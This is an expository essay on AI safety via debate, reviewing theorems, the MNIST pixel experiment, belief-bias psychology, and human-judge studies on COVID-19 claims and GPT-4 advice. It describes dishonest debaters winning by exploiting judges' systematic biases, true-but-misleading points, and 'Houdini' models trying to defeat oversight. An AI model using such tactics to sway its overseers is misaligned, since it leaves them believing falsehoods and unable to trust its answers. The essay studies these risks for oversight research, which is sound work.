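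A second judge has no idea which two-digit numbers are prime and guesses, but multiplies reliably. Under the original rules, this judge does much worse than the one who was wrong about 91. Under the new rules, the second judge reaches the right verdict every time, while the first does so only if willing to trust the multiplication over memory. No single score for judging ability would rank the two judges correctly under both sets of rules.

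A judge's average accuracy therefore matters less than whether the judge can check something more basic than the false belief. If a judge who believes 91 is prime also forgets what 7 × 13 is, Bob can ask the judge to add up seven thirteens. If the judge would rather doubt the addition than accept that 91 isn't prime, Bob has no more basic step to offer.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* similarly requires any experiment on debate to include some facts that the judge can recognise as true or look up. For example, two people who have seen the result of a coin flip can't usefully debate it before a judge who hasn't.

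Counting primes is also an unusually favourable case, because the counts for two halves add up to the count for the whole. Irving and colleagues expect debate to work perfectly when considerations combine this simply, but they are unsure whether it works in general. Weighing several pieces of uncertain evidence, for instance, may require methods of probabilistic reasoning the judge has never learned. The honest debater would then have to persuade the judge that the method is sound before using it, and might fail.

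### When human judgement defines the right answer

Later theorems give human judgement a more explicit role. The original theory allowed the debaters unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might have needed an exponential number of steps to work out the truth. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) address this weakness in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* with protocols that let the honest debater win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

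The complexity argument also treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions without revealing how it reached its answers. This is closer to a real person than an algorithm whose every step is known. Modelling the judge this way also gives a reason to have two debaters. A well-known theorem shows that one powerful but untrusted system can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The theorem fails once the computation can consult a black box, but two competing systems can still make efficient checking possible.

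The most important result for training is that the number of human judgements need not grow with the length of the task. If a model drafts a long legal contract, a person may have to read only a small, fixed number of sentences, chosen through the debate, to give feedback.

These theorems define correctness by the oracle's answers. The main result in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* covers computations that "can be correctly judged with queries to human judgement". A procedure that counts the primes below 100 by asking the judge about each number will reach 26 if the judge thinks 91 is prime. By the theorem's standard, 26 is then correct and the debater who says 25 is dishonest.

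The theorem guarantees that a few judgements will lead to the same verdict as a great many, so it provides no protection when the great many would also have been wrong. That may be acceptable for questions about what a person wants, where nobody else's answer would be more correct, but it is less acceptable for questions of fact.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for inconsistent judges. The oracle may be random, answering yes to a question on one occasion and no to the same question on another. If the honest side wins two debates out of three, the majority result over many repeated debates will almost certainly be right. This works because the errors are independent, so repetition won't correct a judge who is sure that 91 is prime and says so every time.

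Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have since taken up this problem. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* identifies systematic human error as a weak point of debate and looks for a stronger protocol that would partly correct for it. According to *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, a summary of talks published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Konstantinos Voudouris of AISI found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit systematic biases in the judge.

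### Where the liar found the judge's mistakes

In the original paper, Irving and colleagues tested the complexity argument only once, in a 2018 experiment with handwritten digits and a judge that made mistakes. They took the images from MNIST, a standard collection, and trained the judge beforehand on randomly chosen pixels of the pen stroke.

Each player named a digit before revealing any pixels, and at the end the judge decided which of the two digits fitted better. The players couldn't lie about a pixel, but the dishonest one could choose misleading pixels.

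Irving and colleagues used a search program to choose the players' moves instead of training the players. Before each move, the program tried 10,000 continuations and used the judge to determine how each would end. This let both sides play close to their best against this particular judge. For every image, the researchers ran games with each of the nine possible wrong digits and counted a win for the liar if any of the nine succeeded.

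| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy if the liar need not name a digit in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Debate helped the weaker judge more. It raised the four-pixel judge's accuracy by 37 percentage points and the six-pixel judge's by 29.5, which left the two almost level. If there is a threshold below which debate makes a judge worse, both judges were above it. But the comparison involves only two judges, and the six-pixel judge also saw a longer debate.

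The rules also made a large difference, even though the judge's ability stayed the same. When the liar could change their story during the game, the four-pixel judge lost most of the benefit. If the honest player also had to move first, the judge was right only 51.0% of the time, hardly better than with random pixels.

The successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, which also shows how an average can mislead. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The search program found the judge's weaknesses without being told where they were, by trying different moves and keeping the ones that won, as a debater in training would.

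These digits played the same role for the network as 91 did for the judge of primes. If the rules had let the honest player reveal blank spots to a judge trained to understand them, a blank spot might have refuted a false claim the way "7 × 13 = 91" does. The comparison is imperfect because the network, though prone to misreading certain shapes, had no prior belief about an image before the debate began and had no way to reject a pixel.

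### Debate as an amplifier

In 2019, Irving and Askell described the threshold without relying on complexity theory. They suggested that debate might act as an amplifier, making some judges better than they are alone. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust when someone points out the bias could end up with unbiased debates. A judge who can check facts but doesn't know which ones to check could learn from an honest debater where to look.

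Debate could leave a weaker judge worse off than before. A judge who gladly accepts any statement that supports their prejudice would reward debaters for making more such statements. One with a strong confirmation bias might accept misleading evidence and reject every explanation of why it is misleading. A debater's best strategy would then be to exploit these weaknesses.

If debate improves strong judges and harms weak ones, there should be a threshold between the two. Majority voting has such a threshold. A majority is right more often than its individual voters when each is right slightly more than half the time, and less often when each is right slightly less than half the time. But Irving and Askell warn that the threshold model "is only intuition". The region between clear success and clear failure could be very large, and the threshold could vary so much from question to question that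 even quite strong judges would be inadequate for many of them.

The prime-counting judge shows how the last of these could happen. With the original rules, that judge reaches the right answer for every range from 1 up to 90 or less. The judge reaches the wrong answer for every longer range because it includes 91, even though the questions look alike.

Irving and Askell leave open whether people who judge well in one field also judge well in others. Expertise often fails to carry over, but they think skill at evaluating arguments might. The answer matters for the threshold because researchers can measure judges only on questions with known answers, and debate is meant for questions without them.

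*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) offers some evidence on whether ability is a single scale. It describes games between a "Houdini", which tries to defeat oversight, and a "Guard", usually a less capable model, which tries to prevent this. It separates general ability from skill at a particular game, and rates each model separately as Guard and as Houdini. It models skill at a game as a curve that starts flat, rises with general ability over some range, and then levels off. If judging debates follows a similar curve, the rising part would be the intermediate region that Irving and Askell worried about.

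The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the odds depend only on the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. Under this model, no Guard is permanently good enough, because a stronger Houdini can always appear. Debate is supposed to avoid this problem by making Bob stronger along with Alice. This works only if Bob's extra strength helps him persuade this judge, which it doesn't in the case of 91.

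Recent experiments with language models as judges also fit poorly with a single threshold. In their October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues tested two models that were right about 85% of the time before seeing a debate. After the debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The fall was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.068), so it may have been due to chance. But if we could tell from a judge's accuracy before the debate which side of a threshold it was on, these two should have moved in the same direction.

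In one of their training experiments, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge so that it could no longer solve the mathematics problems by itself. When Alice gave an answer and Bob criticised it, Bob easily swayed this judge. When Alice could also reply, the judge did much better and was nearly as accurate as the normal judge had been without the reply. The extra turn helped the weak judge more than the normal one, which is the reverse of what a simple amplifier would do. Perhaps even the weakened judge was above the threshold. If so, the threshold must depend on the number of turns, because the same judge did badly with one turn fewer.

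*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* identifies two conditions for debate to improve on consultancy, in which a single adviser has no opponent. The tasks were programming and logic problems whose answers a computer could verify. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a judge can be too good for a given critic to help. The judge also had to treat the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the two pairings of models where debate made no difference, the judge checked far less once a critic joined, and treated the criticism as testimony to summarise. Such a judge might multiply 7 by 13 correctly whenever asked and still rule that 91 is prime, because it noted only that Bob disagreed.

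## How a prior belief changes the weight a judge gives to an argument

A judge who is confidently wrong may still be easy to correct, provided each of Bob's points counts for what it is worth. Belief bias is a different problem, because it makes his points count for less. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, separates the two:

odds after a point = odds before it × weight of the point

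The weight of the evidence is how likely it would be if one answer were true, divided by how likely it would be if the other were true.

Suppose the judge in the seasons debate is 90% sure that summer is hot because Earth is nearer the Sun, which gives odds of 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. If each of Bob's points is three times as likely when Alice is wrong as when she is right, each one divides those odds by three. One point brings them to 3 to 1, or 75%, and two bring them to even. After three points, the judge gives Alice a 25% chance of being right, and Bob wins.

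A judge with belief bias hears the same points but gives each a weight of, say, 1.2 instead of 3. After three points, this judge is still 84% sure that Alice is right. After twelve, the odds are almost exactly even, and Bob needs a thirteenth to win. If the judge gives contrary points a weight of 1, they don't change the odds, and Bob can't win however long the debate lasts.

| Judge's initial confidence in Alice | Weight of each of Bob's points | Points Bob needs to win |
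|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 3 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 7 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 13 |
| 99.9% | 1.2 | 38 |
| 90% | 1 | No number is enough |

Raising the judge's confidence from 90% to 99.9% multiplies the odds by 111, but Bob needs only four more points to make up the difference if the judge weighs them properly. A strong prior belief is therefore a smaller obstacle than a modest one that also distorts the judge's view of the evidence.

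Alice's own arguments make the distortion worse. Suppose she makes true but misleading points, such as the remark about the fire, and each doubles the odds in her favour. With an unbiased judge, each exchange multiplies her odds by 2/3, and Bob wins after six exchanges. If the judge instead counts her points in full but lets each of Bob's divide her odds by only 1.2, each exchange multiplies them by about 1.7. A longer debate then strengthens the false belief of the judge, who is 98% sure of it after three exchanges.

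The weights multiply only if the points are independent, which real points rarely are. Thirteen versions of the same observation add little more weight than one. Bob can also follow only one path, so he may not have thirteen turns, or even three.

Giving an argument little weight isn't always a sign of bias. If Bob merely asserts that Earth is closest to the Sun in January, a sensible judge should barely change their mind, because a liar might say the same. Photographs showing that the Sun looks larger in January deserve more weight because they would be hard to produce if the claim were false. The judge shows belief bias by discounting even the photographs because they support a conclusion the judge doesn't believe.

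### A wrong prior with correct updating

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, worked out when truth wins before a judge who follows Bayes' rule. In their simplest model, called feature debate, a world is a long list of numbers, and the question is about a quantity that depends on them. Each argument reveals one number, which the debaters can't lie about because the judge could check it. A debater does better the closer their answer is to the judge's final belief and the further the opponent's answer is from it.

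When the pieces of evidence are independent, the model works like the seasons calculation. Their weights add on a logarithmic scale, so each debater should use their strongest points. The verdict then depends on the judge's prior plus the total strength of one side's best points minus that of the other's.

Kovařík and Carey mention that some debates might be so biased that no number of arguments would let an honest debater convince the judge. They prove that this can't happen in a feature debate if each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant numbers, because an honest debater can then reveal all of them, whatever the opponent does.

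If a debate is one turn too short for the honest debater to make the full case, the judge can end up believing the opposite of the truth. Suppose the true answer is "yes" only because ten separate conditions all hold. The honest debater has to establish all ten, while the liar only has to avoid mentioning them. If the honest debater can establish one condition per turn and has only nine turns, the judge may answer "no".

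They suggest that future work study a judge who starts with the wrong prior but updates correctly on whatever the debaters reveal. The result about having enough turns already covers part of this case. Once the judge knows every relevant number, the answer follows from the numbers and the prior no longer matters, unless the judge had ruled out the truth completely. Otherwise, a wrong prior can do harm only if the debate ends before all those numbers are known.

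Belief bias affects how the judge updates, so the guarantee doesn't apply. A judge who gives contrary evidence no weight could see the whole list and keep the old answer.

One proposed way to spot unreliable debates is to reverse the order in which the debaters speak and suspect any debate whose outcome changes much. This test would probably miss the effect of the judge's prior belief. In the seasons example, the judge who gives Bob's points a weight of 1.2 reaches the same wrong verdict in either order, because the order of multiplication doesn't change the result.

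### Judging whether a conclusion follows

The figure of 1.2 was invented. Psychologists have mostly used syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, to measure how strongly belief affects people's judgments of arguments. In the 1983 experiments, Evans and colleagues wrote both valid arguments, whose conclusions had to be true if the premises were, and invalid ones. Half the conclusions of each kind were believable and half were not. The table gives a shortened version of their cigarette example, with the percentage of people who accepted each kind of argument. The percentages cover several topics, including police dogs and millionaires.

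| Argument | Valid? | Believable? | Experiment 1 (24 people) | Experiment 2 (64 people) | Experiment 3 (32 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | Yes | Yes | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Nothing addictive is cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | Yes | No | 46% | 62% | 53% |
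| Nothing addictive is cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No | Yes | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | No | No | 8% | 13% | 6% |

The middle two rows have the same premises. People accepted the invalid conclusion more often than the valid one because it sounded right. In a debate, Alice would offer the invalid conclusion and Bob the valid one.

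In the first experiment, each student read four passages of about 80 words that resembled news articles. They had to assume that everything in the passage was true and say whether a conclusion necessarily followed. They could take as long as they liked, and afterwards they explained their answers. The second experiment tested whether the passages or the explanations had caused the effect. Some students saw only the premises, and others didn't have to explain their answers, but the pattern was the same. In the third, Evans and colleagues rewrote the instructions to stress that the conclusion had to follow from the passage alone. Students were still right only 43% of the time when logic and belief conflicted, compared with 97% when the two agreed.

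Later studies found similar effects. *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?* used a short version of the task, in which participants were right 99% of the time when belief and logic agreed and 55% when they conflicted. The difference was smaller in *Effects of Depressed Mood on Syllogistic Reasoning*, where people correctly judged 70% of the syllogisms with believable content and 63% of those with unbelievable content. Replacing the human judge with a language model may not help, because *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* found that such models also reason differently depending on what an argument is about.

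In the third experiment, people accepted 91% of valid arguments for believable conclusions and 67% of invalid ones. By Bayes' rule, knowing only that someone accepted such an argument raises the odds that it was valid by a factor of just 1.4, compared with about 9 for unbelievable conclusions. Debaters learn from the judge's verdicts, so a verdict for a believable claim gives them little information about whether the argument for it was good.

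When explaining their answers, the students who accepted a valid argument for an unbelievable conclusion tended to mention the premises, while those who rejected it more often brought up irrelevant information. Evans and colleagues think that some of these explanations were rationalisations, which the students produced after they had already decided based on belief. If a judge who comments on the arguments in a debate does the same, Bob may spend a turn answering an objection that had nothing to do with the judge's decision.

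The order in which students mentioned the premises and the conclusion mattered too. *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task* summarises the 1983 recordings as showing that belief had most influence on people who began with the conclusion, while those who began with the premises reasoned better. Better reasoners may simply start with the premises, in which case making everyone do so would achieve little. Debate makes the judge start with the conclusions, since both debaters state their answers before arguing. Reversing this order would have a drawback, because in the experiment with handwritten digits, the honest debater did much better when the liar had to name a digit in advance.

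### Poor reasoning or a readiness to agree

The table also shows that validity made more difference when the conclusion was unbelievable. In the third experiment, people accepted valid arguments 47 percentage points more often than invalid ones if the conclusion was unbelievable, but only 24 points more often if it was believable. For decades, most psychologists thought this meant that people reason better about conclusions they doubt.

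Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, describe two explanations for belief bias. According to the "selective scrutiny" account, people check the logic only when they find the conclusion unbelievable. According to the "misinterpreted necessity" account, they misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow, so they accept a believable conclusion that is consistent with the premises even when the premises don't establish it.

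Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that the larger gap could be a statistical illusion. They used signal detection theory, which assumes that every argument gives a person an impression of its strength and that the person says "valid" if the impression exceeds a cut-off. A believable conclusion might only lower the cut-off, leaving the person just as able to tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

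A made-up example shows how this could produce the gap. Suppose valid arguments seem stronger than invalid ones by one standard deviation on average, whatever the conclusion. With a low cut-off for accepting arguments, a person might accept 93% of valid ones and 69% of invalid ones, a gap of 24 points. With a higher cut-off, the same person might accept 69% and 31%, a gap of 38 points. The person's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones is the same in both cases, even though the larger gap suggests better reasoning in the second.

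To test this idea, Dube and colleagues asked people how sure they were of each answer. The ratings show how many valid and invalid arguments a person would accept at different cut-offs, and plotting one against the other gives a curve. The results for believable and unbelievable conclusions fell on the same curve, as they should if belief changes only the cut-off. Klauer and Kellen disputed this analysis, and Dube and colleagues defended it. The wider disagreement is partly about whether impressions of strength come in degrees. In a rival family of models, people either detect that an argument is valid or guess.

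Dube and colleagues had also pooled the answers of many people, which can distort the curve. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, therefore reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants, using a model that allowed for differences between people, arguments and studies. On a scale where 0 means guessing, people's ability to tell valid from invalid arguments was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely.

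This is good evidence that belief mainly changes people's willingness to say "valid", though there are exceptions to this average result. More analytical reasoners told valid from invalid arguments better when the conclusion was unbelievable. In Trippas, Handley and Verde's *The SDT model of belief bias*, believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones. A change of cut-off alone also doesn't explain the percentages from the third 1983 experiment. Treating them as if they came from one person gives an ability of about 0.9 for believable conclusions and 1.6 for unbelievable ones, though such pooling can mislead.

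The curve's shape is also uncertain. *Modeling causal conditional reasoning data using SDT* examined arguments from if–then statements, such as one linking oil prices to petrol prices. Belief again changed the cut-off but not accuracy. However, the points lay on a straight line, whereas signal detection theory usually predicts a curve.

Debate has a better chance if belief only moves the cut-off, because the judge can still tell Bob's good arguments from bad ones but demands more before agreeing with him. If the judge applies this stricter standard once, at the final verdict, it works like a stronger prior belief, and Bob needs a few more points. If the judge applies it to every point separately and forgets those that fall short, most of Bob's evidence may be lost, and he needs closer to thirteen points than three. The syllogism experiments can't distinguish these cases, because people judged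 one argument for each conclusion and never had to combine several.

If people reason worse about believable conclusions, Alice's arguments are the greater danger. Under selective scrutiny, the judge examines Bob's argument carefully but accepts Alice's without checking it. An honest debater should want careful examination, so Bob should show the judge the gap in Alice's reasoning before adding more evidence. For example, he could point out that a hand warms up near a fire whether or not distance causes the seasons. If the judge misunderstands what it means for a conclusion to follow from premises, Bob needs a counterexample, a case where Alice's premises are true and her conclusion is false.

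Keeping each step of an argument simple helps limit the influence of a judge's prior belief. *When fast logic meets slow belief* tested how much belief interferes with judgments of validity, and the reverse. The interference was equal in both directions for moderately complex problems, but for the most complex syllogisms, belief interfered more with judgments of validity than the reverse. This favours debates that recurse until the disagreement is about one small inference, provided the judge's false belief isn't about that inference.

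### Time pressure and emotion

Irving and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether time pressure makes belief bias worse. When Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005) gave people only ten seconds for each syllogism, belief bias increased substantially and people gave fewer logically correct answers. This fitted the common theory that people first answer quickly from belief and may then correct that answer through slower reasoning.

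Evans, Handley and Bacon (2009) did not find that time pressure increased the bias. They used if–then inferences instead of syllogisms, so both results may be right for their own tasks. Shubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) cite the 2009 result as a challenge to the theory that belief acts quickly and correction comes slowly. They also cite a 2017 study by Newman, Gibb and Thompson, which suggests that extra time may even lead people to rely more on belief. Thompson (2018) notes that people in the 2017 study could give answers consistent with logic or probability under a very tight deadline.

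Relying on slower judging to remove the bias would therefore be risky. However, people in these experiments had only their own thoughts to consider during the extra time. Debate judges would also have arguments from both sides, so extra time could help or hurt for reasons the experiments didn't examine.

The evidence on emotion is thinner and would not justify upsetting judges to make them fairer. Irving and colleagues cite Goel and Vartanian (2011) for the finding that strong negative emotions reduced belief bias, and call this somewhat counterintuitive. *Dissociable Neural Systems Underwrite Logical Reasoning in the Context of Induced Emotions* reports the opposite tendency. Its participants rated emotional or neutral pictures and then judged syllogisms. When logic and belief conflicted, they tended to do worse after positive and negative pictures than after neutral ones, with accuracy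 falling to chance. But the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.081), and the degrees of freedom in the analysis imply only 13 participants.

### Arguments with nobody to answer them

The people in the 1983 experiments had to take the premises as true, but a judge in a debate must also decide whether to believe them, and may reject Bob's premise before considering what follows from it. The experiments therefore measure only part of Bob's difficulty.

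Their unbelievable conclusions were also fairly mild. In the first experiment, other students rated them between 2.75 and 3.81 on average, on a scale from 1 (completely unbelievable) to 7 (completely believable). A judge who is sure that distance causes the seasons would probably rate Bob's answer lower than that, so the bias might be stronger. The believable conclusions were also true, so anyone who relied on belief still ended up with a true statement, but in the debates that worried Irving and colleagues, the judge's belief is false.

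Above all, nobody in the syllogism experiments argued back, and the participants couldn't ask questions. For example, this argument is invalid: nothing addictive is cheap, some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. In a debate, an opponent could use one turn to ask the judge to imagine a world in which only cigarettes are addictive, but the cheap ones aren't. Both premises are true in that world and the conclusion is false. The participants had to think of such a case by themselves. A judge with a strong belief bias might still object that all cigarettes are addictive.

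## Experiments with judges who start from a false belief

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues tested how prior beliefs affect judges. They recruited people with known views on COVID-19 and had two AI systems debate in front of them whether particular claims were true. The paper contains some of the most direct evidence on whether debate can correct a judge who starts out wrong.

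### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States and picked 68 as judges. Half had mainstream views on COVID-19, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that masks and vaccines didn't work. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had already checked against scientific papers. Two of the claims were that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical masks and that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients in hospital with COVID-19.

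A debate session had four steps and took about 11 minutes.

1. The judge said whether the claim was true or false, and how sure they were on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. Two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They could cite web pages, but the judge didn't get to read them.
3. After each round, the judge could question either debater.
4. The judge answered again, with a new confidence rating and an explanation.

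The judges also took part in consultancy sessions, in which one copy of GPT-4o argued for an assigned answer and the judge questioned it. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy because consultancy resembles ordinary training on human feedback, where a system learns to convince a person and no opponent points out its mistakes. The assigned answer is wrong about half the time, so a judge who always trusted GPT-4o would do no better than chance.

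There were 448 sessions of each kind. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Consultancy, in which judges hear from a lone adviser, made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. After the sessions, mainstream judges were therefore 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, compared with only 4.7 points for sceptics.

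The sceptics' accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy, but the paper gives two p-values for this difference. It is reported in the text as not significant (*p* = 0.2), but a chart caption gives *p* < 0.01. A standard test on the number of right answers, 149 of 216 with debate and 142 of 221 with consultancy, gives about 0.3. The caption therefore appears to be wrong, and the experiment doesn't establish that debate works better than consultancy for sceptics.

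The comparison also wasn't randomised. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore probably more careful on average, and they had more practice, which may explain part of the gap.

### Wrong views and wrong answers

Sceptics were almost as accurate as mainstream judges before the debates, so a judge's general view of the pandemic was a poor predictor of whether they would be wrong about a particular claim. For instance, someone who trusts masks might wrongly reject the claim that cloth ones are less effective. To learn how debate affects a judge who already believes Alice, we have to look at the sessions where the judge's first answer was wrong.

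The published percentages imply that the judge started with the wrong answer in 165 sessions. Debate corrected the judge in 74 of them, or 45%. Sceptics were no harder to correct than mainstream judges, with 38 of their 82 wrong answers becoming right, compared with 36 of 83. In the other 283 sessions, the judge started with the right answer but gave it up after the debate in 43, or 15%.

Judges were about three times as likely to give up a false answer as a true one, which supports the claim that lies are harder to defend. But when the judge began by agreeing with Alice's false claim, Alice won 55% of the time.

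Whether this would reward lying in training depends on how many judges share the mistake. If the same rates applied to every claim, the honest debater would win most debates about a claim unless more than about 87% of judges started out wrong. But the rates probably differ from claim to claim. An average of 45% could mean that judges give up each false belief about half the time, or that they always give up some and never give up others. In the second case, debaters would learn to tell lies that match the beliefs judges never give up.

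### Strongly held errors

Rahman and colleagues also divided the sessions by how sure the judge was at the start. The counts below follow from their percentages.

| Initial confidence | Wrong answers corrected by debate | Wrong answers corrected by consultancy | Right answers lost in debate | Right answers lost in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 16 of 26 (61.5%) | 15 of 28 (53.6%) | 4 of 34 (11.8%) | 11 of 27 (40.7%) |
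| Moderate (40–70) | 35 of 70 (50.0%) | 33 of 71 (46.5%) | 18 of 89 (20.2%) | 31 of 87 (35.6%) |
| Strong (70–100) | 23 of 69 (33.3%) | 31 of 74 (41.9%) | 21 of 160 (13.1%) | 43 of 161 (26.7%) |

The more confident judges were in a wrong answer, the less often debate corrected them. Belief bias could explain this, but an unbiased judge who starts out more confident also needs more evidence to change their mind, and three rounds may not have supplied enough. Separating the two explanations would require measuring how much each argument changed the judge's confidence, but the experiment recorded confidence only at the beginning and the end.

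Debate barely improved the accuracy of confident judges, which rose from 69.9% to 70.7%. It corrected 23 of their errors but caused 21 new ones. Across all judges, debate added a net 31 correct answers, 29 of them from judges with low or moderate confidence. Confident judges were still more likely to abandon a false answer than a true one, but they started with more than twice as many true answers as false ones.

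For these judges, the share who must start out wrong for a lie to win most debates falls from 87% to about 69%. A popular misconception, such as the one about the seasons, might well be that widespread.

The correction rate for strongly held errors is also rather uncertain. Even if the 69 sessions were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 45%, and they weren't fully independent because each judge took part in several debates. Consultancy corrected a larger share of strongly held errors than debate did, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.29).

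Debate made judges' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives a claim and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. Judges scored 0.272 before the debates, worse than if they had always said 50%, and 0.231 afterwards. Consultancy made the score worse, from 0.266 to 0.335.

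Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a debate became about 10 points more confident in their mistaken belief. After consultancy, the increase was about 20 points.

### What an opponent costs and what it protects

The consultancy sessions also show how well Bob does without Alice to contradict him. The adviser argued for the truth in some sessions and for the falsehood in others.

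| What the judge heard | Judge started wrong and ended right | Judge started right and stayed right |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser arguing for the truth | 62 of 83 (74.7%) | 121 of 135 (89.6%) |
| One adviser arguing for the falsehood | 17 of 90 (18.9%) | 69 of 140 (49.3%) |
| A debate between the two | 74 of 165 (44.8%) | 240 of 283 (84.8%) |

When Bob, the honest adviser, argued alone, he corrected three-quarters of the judges who started out wrong. When Alice defended the false belief, he corrected 45%. Some judges who learn from an honest argument go back to their old answer when someone gives them a reason to.

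The opponent mainly helped judges who started out right. Half of them abandoned the right answer when a lone adviser argued for a false one, but 85% kept it when an opponent also argued for the truth.

With honest and dishonest advisers combined, consultancy corrected 79 of 173 wrong answers (46%), practically the same rate as debate. All of debate's advantage in final accuracy came from the opponent making judges less likely to abandon right answers.

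Some judges changed their answers for reasons that had little to do with the argument. When the adviser defended the judge's own wrong answer, 17 of 90 judges switched to the right one. When it defended the judge's own right answer, 14 of 135 abandoned that answer. These judges may have distrusted the adviser or reconsidered the question themselves. Some of the 74 corrections in the debates probably happened for similar reasons, so Bob's arguments may have caused fewer than 74.

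Debate is worth using only if a lone adviser would often mislead the judge. If judges reacted to honest and dishonest advice as they did in this experiment, an adviser who argued for the truth about 70% of the time would leave them as accurate as debate did, and a more truthful adviser would leave them more accurate. But the reason to use debate is that nobody knows how truthful the adviser is, especially after it has been trained to persuade.

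### Trusting an AI that is usually right

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied judges who got their false beliefs from the AI system they were supposed to check. This is a form of open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses the answer instead of having one assigned. An AI system that gives its own best answer will often be right more than 70% of the time, and people who know this may trust it too much.

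They first reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either people or the model alone. This seemed to show that non-experts could get reliable answers from a model they couldn't fully trust, for instance by cross-examining it.

The reanalysis suggests that part of the gain may have come from people simply answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of the questions and the model gets 70% right, both overall and on the questions the person doesn't know. Together they score 79%, better than the model alone, even though the person catches no errors on questions they couldn't already answer. As the questions get harder, the person knows fewer of the answers, and the joint score falls toward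 the model's own.

The evidence comes from how long people talked to the model. On a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, they wrote an average of 4.5 messages when they got the question right and 5.6 when they got it wrong, and did best when they wrote none. If questioning the model had exposed its mistakes, longer conversations might have helped. But people may have talked longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern. Conversation length made no difference on questions about long stories, which nobody had time to read in full.

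Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people each answered four difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Half of them also saw one argument for each possible answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model (*p* = 0.003), and those who also read the two arguments were right 73% of the time. Reading both arguments may have helped a little, but not enough to do better than accepting the model's answer every time.

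The main experiment gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they chose between two answers and stated how likely each was. They then saw GPT-4's answer, with a warning that it was usually but not always right, and revised their estimate. After researching the question online for about 20 minutes without AI, they gave a final estimate. Half of the freelancers also received research suggestions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

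GPT-4 answered about 75% of the questions correctly. People with the suggestions were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.19). Neither group did better than a person who accepted all of GPT-4's answers without checking would have done.

When GPT-4 was wrong, people became more confident in its answer after seeing it, and more confident still after 20 minutes of research. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. They treated this as confirmation, though it is weak evidence when the searcher doesn't know the field. The research was still of some use, because their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

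The suggestions were of limited help because GPT-4, which wrote them, had also made the mistake. For the 12 questions it got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those it had marked as high priority, the share was 55%.

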